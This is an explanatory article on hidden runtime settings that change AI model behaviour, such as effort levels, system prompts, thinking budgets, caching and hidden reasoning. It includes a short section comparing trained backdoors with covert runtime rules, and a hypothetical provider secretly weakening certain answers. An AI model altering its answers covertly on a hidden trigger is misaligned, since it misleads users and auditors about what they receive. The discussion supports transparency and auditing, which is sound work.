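# Hidden runtime settings that change how AI systems behave

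## What runtime settings are and how they can be hidden

A runtime setting is a value that someone applies to an AI model when it runs and that changes what the system does. It is not something the model learned in training. Examples include how much the model reasons before it answers, the instructions placed ahead of the user's message, the files an AI agent can open, and the rule that decides which of several models will reply. Companies can change all of these without retraining anything, and users often see few of them.

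Turning a model's "thinking" setting on or off can change its answer to the same question. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), Horrocks told several of OpenAI's GPT models that the car was dirty and the carwash was 100 feet away, then asked whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the carwash. GPT-5.5 recommended walking with thinking off and driving with it on. The other GPT models tested showed the same split, except GPT-5.4, which answered incorrectly with either setting.

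Horrocks ran each configuration once, so luck could explain any single pair. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, ran many more trials of nearly the same question on one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied the system prompt, the text a provider or operator places before the user's message. With a ten-line prompt telling it to work through situation, task, action and result, the model answered correctly all 100 times. Jo also tried the prompt of a working interview-coaching product, which contained the same four steps but was more than 60 lines long. With one user profile filled in, the model was wrong all 20 times. Instructions such as "Lead with specifics" had been added to the longer prompt over months of development, and Jo argues that they caused the errors by making the model state a conclusion before reasoning. One answer opened with "Short answer: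 Walk." and then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

### The request and its configuration

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text that a program has mapped to whole numbers. A model's weights are the billions of numbers fixed during training. To answer, the model runs the tokens through the weights, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes this loop and adds that a user's message does not change the weights.

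Programs reach a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests to the provider's servers and receiving replies. Most people never write these requests themselves. They use a harness, the software around the model that assembles its prompt, runs its tools and stores its history. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness. When a user sends a message, Claude Code combines it with the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the project's instruction file, the conversation so far and any files in use.

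The output is then a draw from a probability distribution:

p(y | x, c; θ)

Here y is the output, x the request, θ the weights and c the configuration, meaning the values of all the runtime settings in force at that moment. Because the model produces one token at a time, the expression is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x, c; θ) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, c; θ)

The probability of each token depends on the configuration and on the tokens before it. An instruction that affects only the first few words can therefore determine the rest of the response, as it did when Jo's model opened with a verdict.

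Different parts of the configuration c act at different points. The system prompt and the effort level reach the model as input. Temperature, a number that governs how often less probable tokens get picked, rescales the probabilities after the model has computed them. A limit on output length cuts the text off. A router uses an automatic rule to send each request to one of several models, so the weights θ themselves depend on the request and the configuration. Settings also interfere with one another. Jo notes that setting a temperature through the API switched off Sonnet 4.6's extended thinking, the reasoning text the model can write before its answer, so the trials ran without it.

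Users usually know at least the part of x they typed. They sometimes know the model's name, but the same name can refer to different θ. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the name `opus` in Claude Code refers to Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own API and to the older Opus 4.6 through Microsoft Foundry. Users rarely know all of c, and developers often don't either. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) catalogs poor practices in software that calls language models, including leaving temperature or reasoning effort unset and using a model name that can move to a newer version. In each case, the provider can change how the product behaves without any change to the developer's code.

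### The layers that decide the configuration

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a login test fails and wants the model to work hard on it. Several parties can decide how hard it works.

The first possible source is the developer's own machine. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to the programs it starts, and Claude Code reads one named `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL`. The developer may have set it in a startup file months ago and forgotten about it. A colleague may have set it instead, because Claude Code also reads variables from a settings file that a team can store with the project's code. If the settings file and the developer's shell give different values, Claude Code uses the one in the settings file, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*.

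Developers can also set the effort level openly, by launching a session with `--effort high` or typing `/effort high` midway through. The environment variable for effort overrides both, although most people would expect the latest explicit instruction to prevail. The order is reversed for the choice of model, where `--model` and `/model` override the variable `ANTHROPIC_MODEL`, so a developer who assumes both settings follow the same order will get one of them wrong.

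An administrator can constrain all of this from above. In general, Claude Code ranks its settings sources in the order given in Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*: the organisation's managed settings, the command line, the user's private file for the project, the project's shared file, and last the user's own general file. Effort has an extra rule. Anthropic's *Settings reference* describes a cap, `maxEffortLevel`, that limits even the environment variable, and where several caps exist the lowest applies. For an ordinary turn in the main conversation, then,

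effort = min(cap, first value found among: variable, choice in session, launch option, saved setting, default)

If the variable is set to `low`, the session stays at low even if the user types `/effort high`. If it is set to `max` and the organisation has capped effort at medium, the session runs at medium. Users can change the starting effort level that an administrator writes into the managed settings, but they cannot exceed the cap.

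When nobody sets an effort level, the harness supplies a default that depends on the model. Claude Code starts Opus 5 at high, Opus 5.5 at medium and Opus 4.7 at `xhigh`, and Anthropic cautions that the same level name does not stand for the same underlying value on different models. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety evaluation of coding agents, recorded the requests that harnesses sent and found that another harness requested medium effort from GPT-5.5 but low effort from the newer GPT-5.6-Sol. Anyone comparing the safety of those two models through that harness would also have been comparing two effort levels.

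A harness contributes more than default settings. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gathered public scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done in a computer terminal. The scores covered 20 models, each run under at least three harnesses. For the median model, the score under the best harness was 13.6 percentage points higher than under the worst. The scores came from leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment, so the gap combines the effects of prompts, tools, time limits and effort.

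Some of a harness's behaviour depends on settings it fetches over the network. A feature flag is a switch that turns a behaviour on or off, often remotely and for only some users. Claude Code fetches such flags from Anthropic. A feature can be missing in the first session after installation because the flags haven't arrived yet, then appear in the next session. Turning off telemetry, which sends usage data to the company, also stops Claude Code from fetching flags, so the user loses several features, including the ability to message sessions on other machines. Anthropic documents this, but few people would expect a privacy setting to have that effect.

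Developers can inspect far less of what happens to a request after it leaves their machine. A router may pick the model. aicentral's *The Thinking Dial* recounts that GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in 2025, included a router that automatically selects quick processing or deeper reasoning for each query. The provider may add a system prompt, and a company that resells the model may add another. Horrocks found that GPT-5.2 with thinking off gave the wrong answer in ChatGPT and the right one in Microsoft's Copilot, but the two requests were not identical because the Copilot trial also included an instruction not to search the web or the user's files.

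The deepest settings act on the model's internal computation and add no text to the prompt. As a model turns input tokens into output probabilities, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A provider can shift the model's behaviour by taking the activations h at some point in that computation and adding a steering vector v, so that the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Anthropic listed this method among the ways it might silently weaken certain answers from Claude Fable 5. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* records that the company reversed this policy after public protest.

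### Four questions about hiddenness

Calling a setting "hidden" can mean that it is undocumented, that it is documented on a page few users read, or that its value recently changed without users knowing. It helps to ask separately whether the user knows that the setting exists, what its current value is, when it changes, and what triggers it.

People can know some things about a runtime setting and not others. Most users of a chat product with an automatic mode know that the mode exists, but not what it chose for their last message. A developer who logs every request may notice which day an unfamiliar field changed, but have no idea why. What people know also depends on their role. An administrator who sets an effort cap knows that it exists, what its value is, when it changed and why, while an employee working under the cap may know none of this. People can also learn that a setting exists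 by accident, as they did with a number of unannounced features when Claude Code's source code leaked.

The second question is harder than it looks because a displayed value can be wrong or uninformative. Until a correction in late 2026, Claude Code's status command reported that effort was "currently high" in sessions where the harness sent no effort level. Even a correct label may be uninformative. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) counted the reasoning tokens that models produced and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none on 96.5% of calls at "low" effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, describe reasoning effort as a credence good, the economists' term for a service whose buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, how much of it was needed. Someone who can answer all four questions about a setting may still not know how it affected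 a particular answer.

Four invented cases put the definition to work.

In the first case, a coding tool has a variable that makes the model forget older parts of a long conversation sooner. The manual lists it deep in a table of several hundred rows. A developer's colleague sets it in the project's shared file, and the developer wonders why the agent keeps rereading the same code.

In the second case, a chat company lowers its default effort from high to medium without telling anyone. The effort menu looks the same, with "Default" still selected.

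For two weeks, the third company gives 5% of its subscribers a smaller thinking budget, which is the limit on how many tokens of reasoning the model may write. Its terms of service mention that it runs experiments. Two colleagues with the same subscription send the same prompt, get answers of different quality, and assume the difference is due to chance.

The fourth company runs a classifier, a small program that sorts incoming messages, to detect requests for comparisons with a rival's product. When it finds one, the server adds an instruction to keep the answer vague. The user gets a fluent reply and assumes it is the model's best effort.

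| Invented case | Exists? | Current value? | When it changes? | What triggers it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure variable | Can find out | Can find out | Can find out | Nothing: always on once set |
| Default lowered without notice | Yes | No | No | Nothing: applies to everyone on the default |
| Experiment on some users | Only in general | No | No | No |
| Rule that weakens certain answers | No | No | No | No |

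Different kinds of hidden settings need different remedies. If a setting departs from its default without the user knowing, an on-screen line naming it would fix the problem. If the default itself changes, the developer needs to announce it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it announced in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* that existing users who had never set an effort level would move to `xhigh` automatically. Without the announcement, those users would have seen running time and cost rise with no explanation.

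The experiment is harder for the company to disclose, because telling people which group they are in can change how they judge the answers and spoil the comparison. The company could still publish the dates and the tested setting afterwards. It could also disclose only part of the weakening rule. If it announced that it limits some answers but kept the trigger secret, users still wouldn't know whether a given reply was affected.

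The definition is limited because it measures only what people know, not harm or intent, so an experiment with the colour of a button scores as badly as the experiment with thinking budgets. It also includes "could find out" as a middle grade between yes and no, and people will disagree about how much reading a company can fairly expect of its customers.

### Randomness and backdoors

Two answers can differ even when no setting has changed, because models sample their output and can produce different text from the same x, c and θ. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model answered a version of the carwash question once and then ten more times. Kimi K2.5 was right the first time and in five of the next ten. GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and right in six of the next ten. If a model answers correctly half the time whether its thinking switch is on or off, one trial with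 the switch off and then one with it on will still give a wrong answer followed by a right one a quarter of the time. An observer who sees only those two trials will then wrongly conclude that the switch made the difference.

Repeated runs help separate the effect of settings from random variation. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests models as the software behind transit ticket kiosks, found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 3.60 points below the older Qwen3.5 when both used the same configuration. With each model at its own best configuration, the gap shrank to 0.88, so about 2.7 points of the apparent decline came from settings. Repeated runs of a single system differed by only 0.23 to 0.32 points. The lower figure comes from runs in which the model always chose its most probable token, so servers introduce some variation even without random sampling. Choosing the best configurations on the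 same test cases used for scoring inflates their scores slightly, but the effect of configuration is still much larger than the noise. A user who tries a question only two or three times can't measure this variation and may mistake a modest hidden change for bad luck.

A backdoor is closer to the fourth invented case, because the model's weights are trained to respond to a trigger. For example, someone might train a model so that a certain phrase brings out behaviour that otherwise never appears. In the notation above, planting a backdoor changes θ, and the trigger is part of x. A runtime setting is part of c and does not change the trained weights, even when it selects among several finished models.

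Anthropic trains its models to respond to each effort level, so the response to "low" is in the weights, just as a backdoor's response would be. Effort still counts as a runtime setting because its value comes from outside the user's message and someone can change it without retraining the model. Small sets of extra weights that a provider loads only for flagged requests also count, because the rule for loading them is in the server's software.

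A backdoor is present in every copy of a model's weights and persists until someone retrains or edits the model, whereas a provider can switch a runtime rule on for one group of customers and off again the same day. Forethought argues that undeclared runtime changes would be far easier to hide than undeclared changes to what a company trains its models to do, partly because the runtime changes might affect only a tiny fraction of users.

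A backdoor in a model's weights and a hidden runtime rule can look identical to users. With either one, the model replies normally to ordinary requests and differently to a narrow class of requests. An auditor with a copy of the weights could tell them apart by running the model without the provider's software, because only the backdoor would still respond to its trigger. People who use a closed model through an API can't run this test because they don't have the weights.

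## How reasoning effort and extended thinking are controlled

A developer can include an instruction in the model's input about how much to reason, have the server stop the output after a set number of tokens, or let the model decide how much to reason. Many products combine these methods. Their names do little to distinguish them, since a "budget" may be a firm limit or closer to a request.

### A line in the system prompt

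The easiest method to inspect is in gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published. The software running gpt-oss asks for little reasoning by writing "Reasoning: low" into the system prompt. According to Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026), this line is the whole mechanism. It works because OpenAI trained the model to respond to it.

The reasoning is ordinary text that the model writes before its answer. In Harmony, the output format of gpt-oss, the model writes special markers that put its reasoning in an "analysis" channel and its answer in a "final" channel. A program called a parser splits the text at these markers, so a chat product can show the answer and hide the reasoning.

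If r is the reasoning, a the answer, x the user's request and e the effort line, the probability of a given output is

p(r, a | x, e) = p(r | x, e) · p(a | x, e, r)

The effort line appears in both factors. It affects how the model reasons, and it is still in the prompt when the model writes the answer. It can therefore change an answer even when the model writes no reasoning.

The text that sets reasoning effort can be much longer than the line in gpt-oss. DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, implements maximum effort by adding a paragraph, which a user could have typed, to the system prompt. The paragraph includes the phrase "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and an instruction for the model to test its logic against edge cases.

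DwarfStar turns thinking off by starting the model's reply with the marker that closes the reasoning, so the model continues as though it had already finished thinking. To turn thinking on, it starts the reply with the opening marker. gpt-oss leaves this choice to the model. Ronacher presumes that some closed services also insert these markers, and suspects that OpenAI's closed models read an effort value called "juice", but both are inferences from outside the companies.

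Models can keep writing out their reasoning after thinking is turned off. Ronacher recalls older models that wrote their thoughts as terminal commands and discarded the output. Anthropic's *Thinking* reports a different side effect of turning thinking off. Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, which the harness will not run.

### Token limits

Some interfaces set reasoning effort with a number rather than a level. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a manual mode in which each request sets a token budget, `budget_tokens`, for Claude's reasoning before it answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 models have a similar `thinking_budget`. If a developer leaves it out, the model adjusts how much it reasons, up to 8,192 tokens, according to Google Cloud.

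A thinking budget isn't always a hard limit; Google Cloud calls Gemini's a "soft upper limit". Ronacher argues that budgets misled developers by making reasoning look like something the sampling software controls, when the model is following an instruction. Anthropic's caching rules support this for Claude, because the server writes the thinking configuration, including the budget, into the prompt, where the model can read it. The server could still enforce the budget as well.

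The limit on total output is a hard one. Anthropic calls it `max_tokens` and OpenAI `max_output_tokens`. The server counts tokens as the model produces them and stops at the limit M, even in the middle of a sentence. Reasoning counts towards it:

reasoning tokens + answer tokens ≤ M

A model that reasons for too long can leave no room for its answer. OpenAI warns that developers may pay for a response with no visible text, and recommends that they reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting with its models.

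*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) reports calls in which reasoning used up most of a model's output limit. The study has one copy of a model look at up to 1,024 paragraphs and identify a secretly chosen paragraph by asking yes/no questions of another copy, which sees only that paragraph. At its high setting, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call. On the calls that hit the model's 64,000-token output limit, the visible text never exceeded 1,280 tokens. Raising the limit did not help, because the reasoning grew to fill it.

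Potash's software should have caught replies cut off by the token limit, but it checked for the lower-case label `max_tokens`, which Anthropic uses, and Google writes the label in capitals. The software therefore accepted fragments of abandoned reasoning as moves. This corrupted 96 calls in 33 of Gemini's 68 games, including all eight at the largest size, which Gemini lost. After Potash corrected the check and reran the games at medium, Gemini won six of those eight.

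Software that serves an open-weight model can also limit the reasoning alone. It counts the tokens after the marker that opens the reasoning and inserts the closing marker when the count reaches the budget, which makes the model answer with whatever it has worked out so far. The answer is then complete but may rest on unfinished reasoning, whereas a limit on total output may leave no answer even when the reasoning is complete.

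When applied to each request separately, neither limit caps the total tokens an agent uses on a task. An agent that makes ten requests with `max_tokens` at 16,000 can produce 160,000 tokens. For long tasks, Anthropic offers a "task budget" that covers the whole agent loop, but this too is advice that the model has learned to follow.

### Adaptive thinking

With adaptive thinking, the developer sets no amount. The model decides on each request whether to reason and for how long, and in an agent's work this decision comes up again after every tool result. Suppose Claude is looking for the cause of a failing login test. It might open the obvious file without reasoning, then write a page of reasoning when the log contradicts the code. If it reasons for Tₖ tokens at step k, the total is

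T = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

and any of the terms can be zero. The cost depends on what the agent finds along the way, so the developer can't know it in advance.

The effort setting changes how readily the model starts to reason. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at the two levels above that, `xhigh` and `max`. Anthropic's more recent *Effort* makes an exception for requests that only process a tool result, which can skip thinking at any level. OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks within the same effort level.

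Anthropic has moved its models from thinking budgets to adaptive thinking over several releases. Opus 4.5 accepts only a budget. Opus 4.6 accepts either, although Anthropic has deprecated the budget there, and Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request includes a budget. The default has changed too. If a request has no thinking setting, Opus 4.8 answers without thinking, while Opus 5 thinks adaptively. A developer who changes only the model name in such a request from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 therefore also turns thinking on and pays for the extra tokens.

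### Effort beyond thinking

Anthropic's effort parameter affects all of a model's output tokens, including its reasoning and the calls an agent makes to open a file or run a test. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, higher effort leads Claude to read more files, run more checks and do more work before returning to the user, while at lower effort it tends to ask for missing context rather than use tokens to find it. In Anthropic's example comparing two effort levels, the same prompt generates roughly seven times as many tokens at the higher level.

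Effort still matters when thinking is off. At lower levels, Claude combines several operations into one tool call, makes fewer calls and starts work without describing a plan. Anthropic warns that at low effort, Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, is more likely to skip a search or a check when working from a long agent prompt. A skipped check may matter more to users than a shorter train of thought, and they have little reason to expect one from a menu setting called "effort".

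The length of a reply is a poor guide to the effort level in force, so a user can't infer from a full-length answer that the level was high. Anthropic says that effort affects the visible text, but also that changing it does not reliably shorten responses on Opus 5 and barely changes their length on Claude Fable 5.2.

OpenAI divides the controls differently. Its `reasoning.effort` setting guides how much the model thinks, while `reasoning.mode` chooses between standard and "pro" execution on its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. Pro mode does more model work for each answer. The two settings are independent, so a request can combine pro mode with low effort, and a record that gives only the effort level omits the mode.

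### Words that compete with the setting

Users can also use plain language to ask for more or less reasoning. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage thinking, and "Answer directly without deliberating." to suppress it. A harness can also add these phrases, for example the first at planning steps and the second at routine confirmations, in which case they act as a runtime setting that the user never sees.

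Claude Code applies a fixed order of precedence when two effort settings conflict, but not when the effort level conflicts with an instruction in the prompt. The model receives both, and its training determines how they combine. A request to think hard at low effort will probably produce more reasoning than low effort alone, but there is no way to look up how much more.

Anthropic recommends changing the effort level before trying to steer thinking with prompt instructions. In an earlier version of its guidance on steering, Anthropic calls effort a calibrated control and describes prompt instructions as sensitive to their wording. It advises developers who use such instructions to run the same sample of requests with and without them, then compare how often thinking appears, cost and answer quality. In that version, Anthropic also mentions that the server adds a specialised system prompt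 whenever thinking is active, so the user's instructions may conflict with others that the user didn't write and can't read.

### Directions in the activations

Effort lines and phrases such as "think hard" reach the model as text. A steering vector could change the amount of reasoning without adding any. To look for a suitable direction, a researcher with access to the weights gives the model many problems and records its activations h at the point where it starts to reason. The researcher then averages the activations separately for the problems that led to long and to short reasoning, and subtracts:

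v = mean(h | long reasoning) − mean(h | short reasoning)

The difference alone is weak evidence that v affects reasoning length, because v may reflect differences in topic and wording between hard and easy problems. Researchers can test v by adding αv while the model works on new problems. If the reasoning gets longer when α is positive and shorter when it is negative, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, then v influences reasoning length in that model. A provider could offer such a direction as an effort control or apply it without telling users.

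### Why changing effort can invalidate the cache

Providers reduce computation by caching prompts. When a request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server can reuse the intermediate results it computed for those tokens. The results for each token depend on every token before it, so the server can reuse them only up to the first difference between the two prompts.

The savings can be large because programs resend so much text. In Potash's largest games, the model received the same block of about 126,000 tokens eleven times, a total of about 1.39 million tokens. Coding agents also resend the conversation at each step.

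The effort level is part of the prompt, so changing it can prevent a request from reusing cached tokens. In gpt-oss, the effort level appears in the system prompt, before the whole conversation. Anthropic demonstrates the effect for Claude with a script that asks three questions about the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. The first request stores 3,546 tokens in the cache, and the second reads them all back. The third changes effort from high to medium, reads none, and stores the same 3,546 tokens again. Switching between omitting the setting and explicitly choosing the model's default doesn't prevent reuse, because the server produces the same prompt either way.

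This gives developers a financial reason to keep effort constant within a conversation, even when the work varies in difficulty. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* advises changing effort when the cache will break anyway, such as after compaction, which rewrites much of the conversation to save space.

Both companies have since added a way around the problem by allowing the change to be placed later in the conversation, which leaves the beginning as it was. On its newer models, Anthropic accepts a new effort level in a system message between turns. OpenAI uses an item called `configuration_update`. If a conversation starts at low effort and an update raises it to high, the effort field in OpenAI's response still shows low, so a log that stores only that field, and not the updates, will be wrong from then on.

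### Settings and defaults by developer

The table lists settings for current and recent models. The Claude rows and most of the OpenAI details come from the companies' own documentation, including OpenAI's *gpt 6 astra* for the GPT-6.1 levels. Google Cloud's pages on Gemini are incomplete, so some details come from Vercel, which passes requests on to many providers, and LangChain, which makes a software library for building on models. Potash's comparison of six providers supplies the settings for Grok and for the services run by Z.ai and Moonshot. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, documents the settings it accepts for three of them. The DeepSeek parameter comes from Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual of a library that translates one effort setting for several providers. A dash marks a value that these sources don't give.

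| Model and service | Parameter | Values | Default | Can thinking be off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | `output_config.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | `output_config.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | `output_config.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | Only before the first action, at high effort or below |
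| Claude Haiku 5.5 | `output_config.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | `reasoning.effort` | low, medium and others | – | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | `reasoning.effort` | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | `reasoning.effort` | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes |
| Gemini 3 and later | `thinking_level` | from minimal to high, depending on model | Depends on model | Not on 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro |
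| Gemini 2.5 | `thinking_budget` | a number of tokens, or −1 for dynamic | Automatic, up to 8,192 | Yes, with a budget of 0 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | `reasoning_effort` | from low to xhigh | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 at Z.ai | `thinking.type` | enabled, disabled | – | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 at Tinfoil | `reasoning_effort` | low is the lightest | max | No |
| Kimi K3 at Moonshot | None offered | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at Tinfoil | `reasoning_effort` | – | max | No |
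| gpt-oss at Tinfoil | `reasoning_effort` | low, medium, high | – | No |
| DeepSeek | `thinking.reasoning_effort` | – | Thinking on | Yes, in DwarfStar |

GLM-5.3 appears twice because its controls depend on who runs it. Potash found an on/off switch for reasoning in the service run by Z.ai, the model's developer. Tinfoil's version always reasons and starts at maximum effort. If a benchmark names only the model, readers can't tell which behavior to expect.

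Defaults also change between model generations. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort, and GPT-5.1 defaults to none. A developer who upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without setting the effort therefore lost reasoning altogether. GPT-5.5 defaults to medium again. LangChain's *thinking level* lists high as the default for every Gemini model from Gemini 3 on, while LangChain's *reasoning effort* refers developers to a separate default for each model.

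On several of the most capable models, developers can lower the effort but can no longer turn thinking off. This removes one source of confusion, because developers can't leave thinking off by accident, but it also gives them less control over cost and delay.

### When software replaces a setting

Google's Gemini 3 uses named thinking levels and has deprecated the older numerical budget. Potash found that if a request contains only the old budget, Gemini 3 ignores it without returning an error and runs the request at the model's default level. A program that sets a budget of 500 tokens to save money may therefore be billed for the default amount of reasoning without any warning.

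Google returns an error when a request contains both a level and a budget, which alerts developers who have only partly updated a program, but those who haven't changed it get no warning. According to Vercel's documentation, Gemini 3 and later models accept the budget for compatibility with older programs, but using it "may result in unexpected performance."

Potash addressed this by having the software record its parameter changes. Each provider's adapter first sends the parameters most likely to work. If the provider returns an error that names a parameter, the adapter removes or replaces it, tries again, and records the change in a field called `dropped_params` in every result file. Readers can then see where the configuration differs from the one Potash intended.

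The log would miss the case that makes it desirable, because the adapter detects a bad parameter from the error, and a Gemini budget sent on its own produces no error. A developer would have to detect that replacement another way, for instance by sending the same requests with a very small and a very large budget and comparing the number of reasoning tokens. If the counts match closely over many runs, the budget probably has no effect.

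An agent's turn can include several requests, as the model calls a tool and receives the result. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a developer switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, the server disables thinking for that request without reporting an error. Anthropic advises developers to check whether thinking was active by looking for thinking blocks, the parts of a response that contain the reasoning.

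Tools that sit between a user and a model can also change the requested settings. According to HexDocs' *Models and Reasoning Configuration*, a kit for building on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, changes an unsupported effort level to the nearest supported one, so a request for `xhigh` on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini becomes `high`. Nette's library maps `high`, `xhigh` and `max` to a single Gemini level, so raising the setting from `high` to `max` has no effect. Docker ignores a configured temperature while Claude's extended thinking is active, because Anthropic requires a fixed value in that mode. The company Doubleword instead rejects any effort level that a model can't represent, according to its *Reasoning effort*.

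Substitution can prevent outages. If a provider instead rejects a retired parameter, thousands of working programs can break on the same day, and many of their owners would rather get a somewhat different amount of reasoning. Researchers running an experiment or a safety test would rather the request failed, because they would notice a failure but might publish mislabelled results. A provider could serve both groups by accepting the request and returning the value it used. OpenAI already does this for `reasoning.context`, which controls whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns. The response gives the mode in effect, even if the developer asked for "auto".

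### How much of the thinking users see

How much a model reasons and how much of that reasoning the user can read are separate settings. Google says that Gemini's thinking levels and budgets apply to the raw thoughts, not to the summaries. Two lines of visible reasoning may be a summary of thousands of tokens.

People who run open-weight models can read the full text of the model's reasoning, but closed providers show less. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. For its latest models, the developer's organisation may first have to verify its identity to get one. Google also returns only the final output by default, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, but developers can turn on summaries.

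Anthropic lets developers choose between a summary of the model's thinking and an empty thinking block. A different model writes the summary, and no option returns the raw reasoning. The summary was the default through Opus 4.6, but the empty block has been the default since Opus 4.7. A developer who upgraded could have mistakenly concluded that the new model had stopped reasoning because the thinking text disappeared. Docker's agent software requests summaries for its users, so the same model can appear to produce more text there than through Anthropic's own interface.

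Returning an empty thinking block lets the final answer start to arrive sooner, because the server doesn't have to send the reasoning first, but it doesn't lower the price. In one sample response in Anthropic's documentation, 312 of the 348 output tokens were for reasoning. With the thinking omitted, the user would see about 36 tokens and pay for all 348.

Token counts are therefore often the best evidence of how much a closed model reasoned, but providers count them differently. Potash found that OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in the completion total, while xAI reports them separately. One xAI response listed 308 completion tokens and 3,853 reasoning tokens. Treating 308 as the total would have left out more than nine tenths of the output, and the same mistake across the experiment would have understated xAI's costs by about 90%.

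An empty thinking block still carries the full reasoning in encrypted form. The developer's program stores this text, which only Anthropic can read, and sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier thoughts. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for developers who don't want the company to store their conversations.

The provider also decides when that copy stops working. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation when the developer switches to another model family or to a less capable model. It describes the removals as one of its safeguards against distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). From GPT-6.2 on, inserting or editing text ahead of the reasoning also causes it to be removed. A response field lists the reason for each removal. Anthropic also drops reasoning that a newly chosen model can't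 read, and it returns no error. In both cases the visible conversation stays the same, but the model continues without reasoning it had been relying on.

Safety systems can also hide reasoning. According to Anthropic, users of its chat product sometimes see Claude's thinking cut off partway, with a notice that the rest is unavailable, because the system identified a risk of harm or misuse. In the API, the corresponding block contains only encrypted data. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer does not reliably get around this, since several recent Claude models may refuse.

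Ronacher gives a milder reason to keep reasoning separate from answers: the raw text in open-weight models is often long and confusing. That is a good argument for showing a summary first, but it does not explain why a developer who wants the full text can't have it. The companies justify that restriction by citing the risks of misuse and distillation.

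## What changing the reasoning setting does to a model's behaviour

Researchers measure the effect of a reasoning setting by running one model on the same tasks at several levels and keeping everything else the same. Such experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that higher settings nearly always cost more and often improve the average result. Higher settings also make some models worse at some tasks, and their effect on safety depends on the kind of danger.

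### Accuracy

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 language models on two tasks across 30 languages. In the translation task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and other models score how much of the meaning survived. In the grammar task, the model judges whether a sentence is correct. The study made 27 comparisons between a model with reasoning and the same model without it. Reasoning raised the translation score in all 27, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

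Reasoning also improved most models' grammar judgements, but three models got much worse. The grammar score is a correlation between a model's judgements and the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reasoning lowered it by 0.28 for Mistral Small 4, 0.25 for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 0.23 for Grok 4.20. Grok's accuracy dropped from 60% to 49%, even though its translations improved. Burkert and colleagues ruled out that their software had misread Grok's answers. The loss may be smaller on everyday text, because linguists had picked test sentences that fooled other models.

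The benefit of a higher reasoning setting can differ between models on the same task. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again at `high`. Its agreement with the reference grades was 84% both times, while the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. For gpt-oss-120b, tested on a different sample, agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at `xhigh`.

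The best level may also be a middle one. *Parthenon Law* (2026) ran two coding agents on ten legal tasks with 545 grading criteria. GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high, then got worse at `xhigh`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at low or high, and only `max` was slightly better. On a few tasks, accuracy at the top level was less than half that at medium. Ten tasks are too few to determine the best level for either model, but the two clearly responded differently to the setting.

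Average scores hide changes on individual tasks. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels on four benchmarks, including the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. If S₁ is the set of tasks solved at the lower level and S₂ the set solved at the higher one, then

change in score = |S₂ \ S₁| − |S₁ \ S₂|

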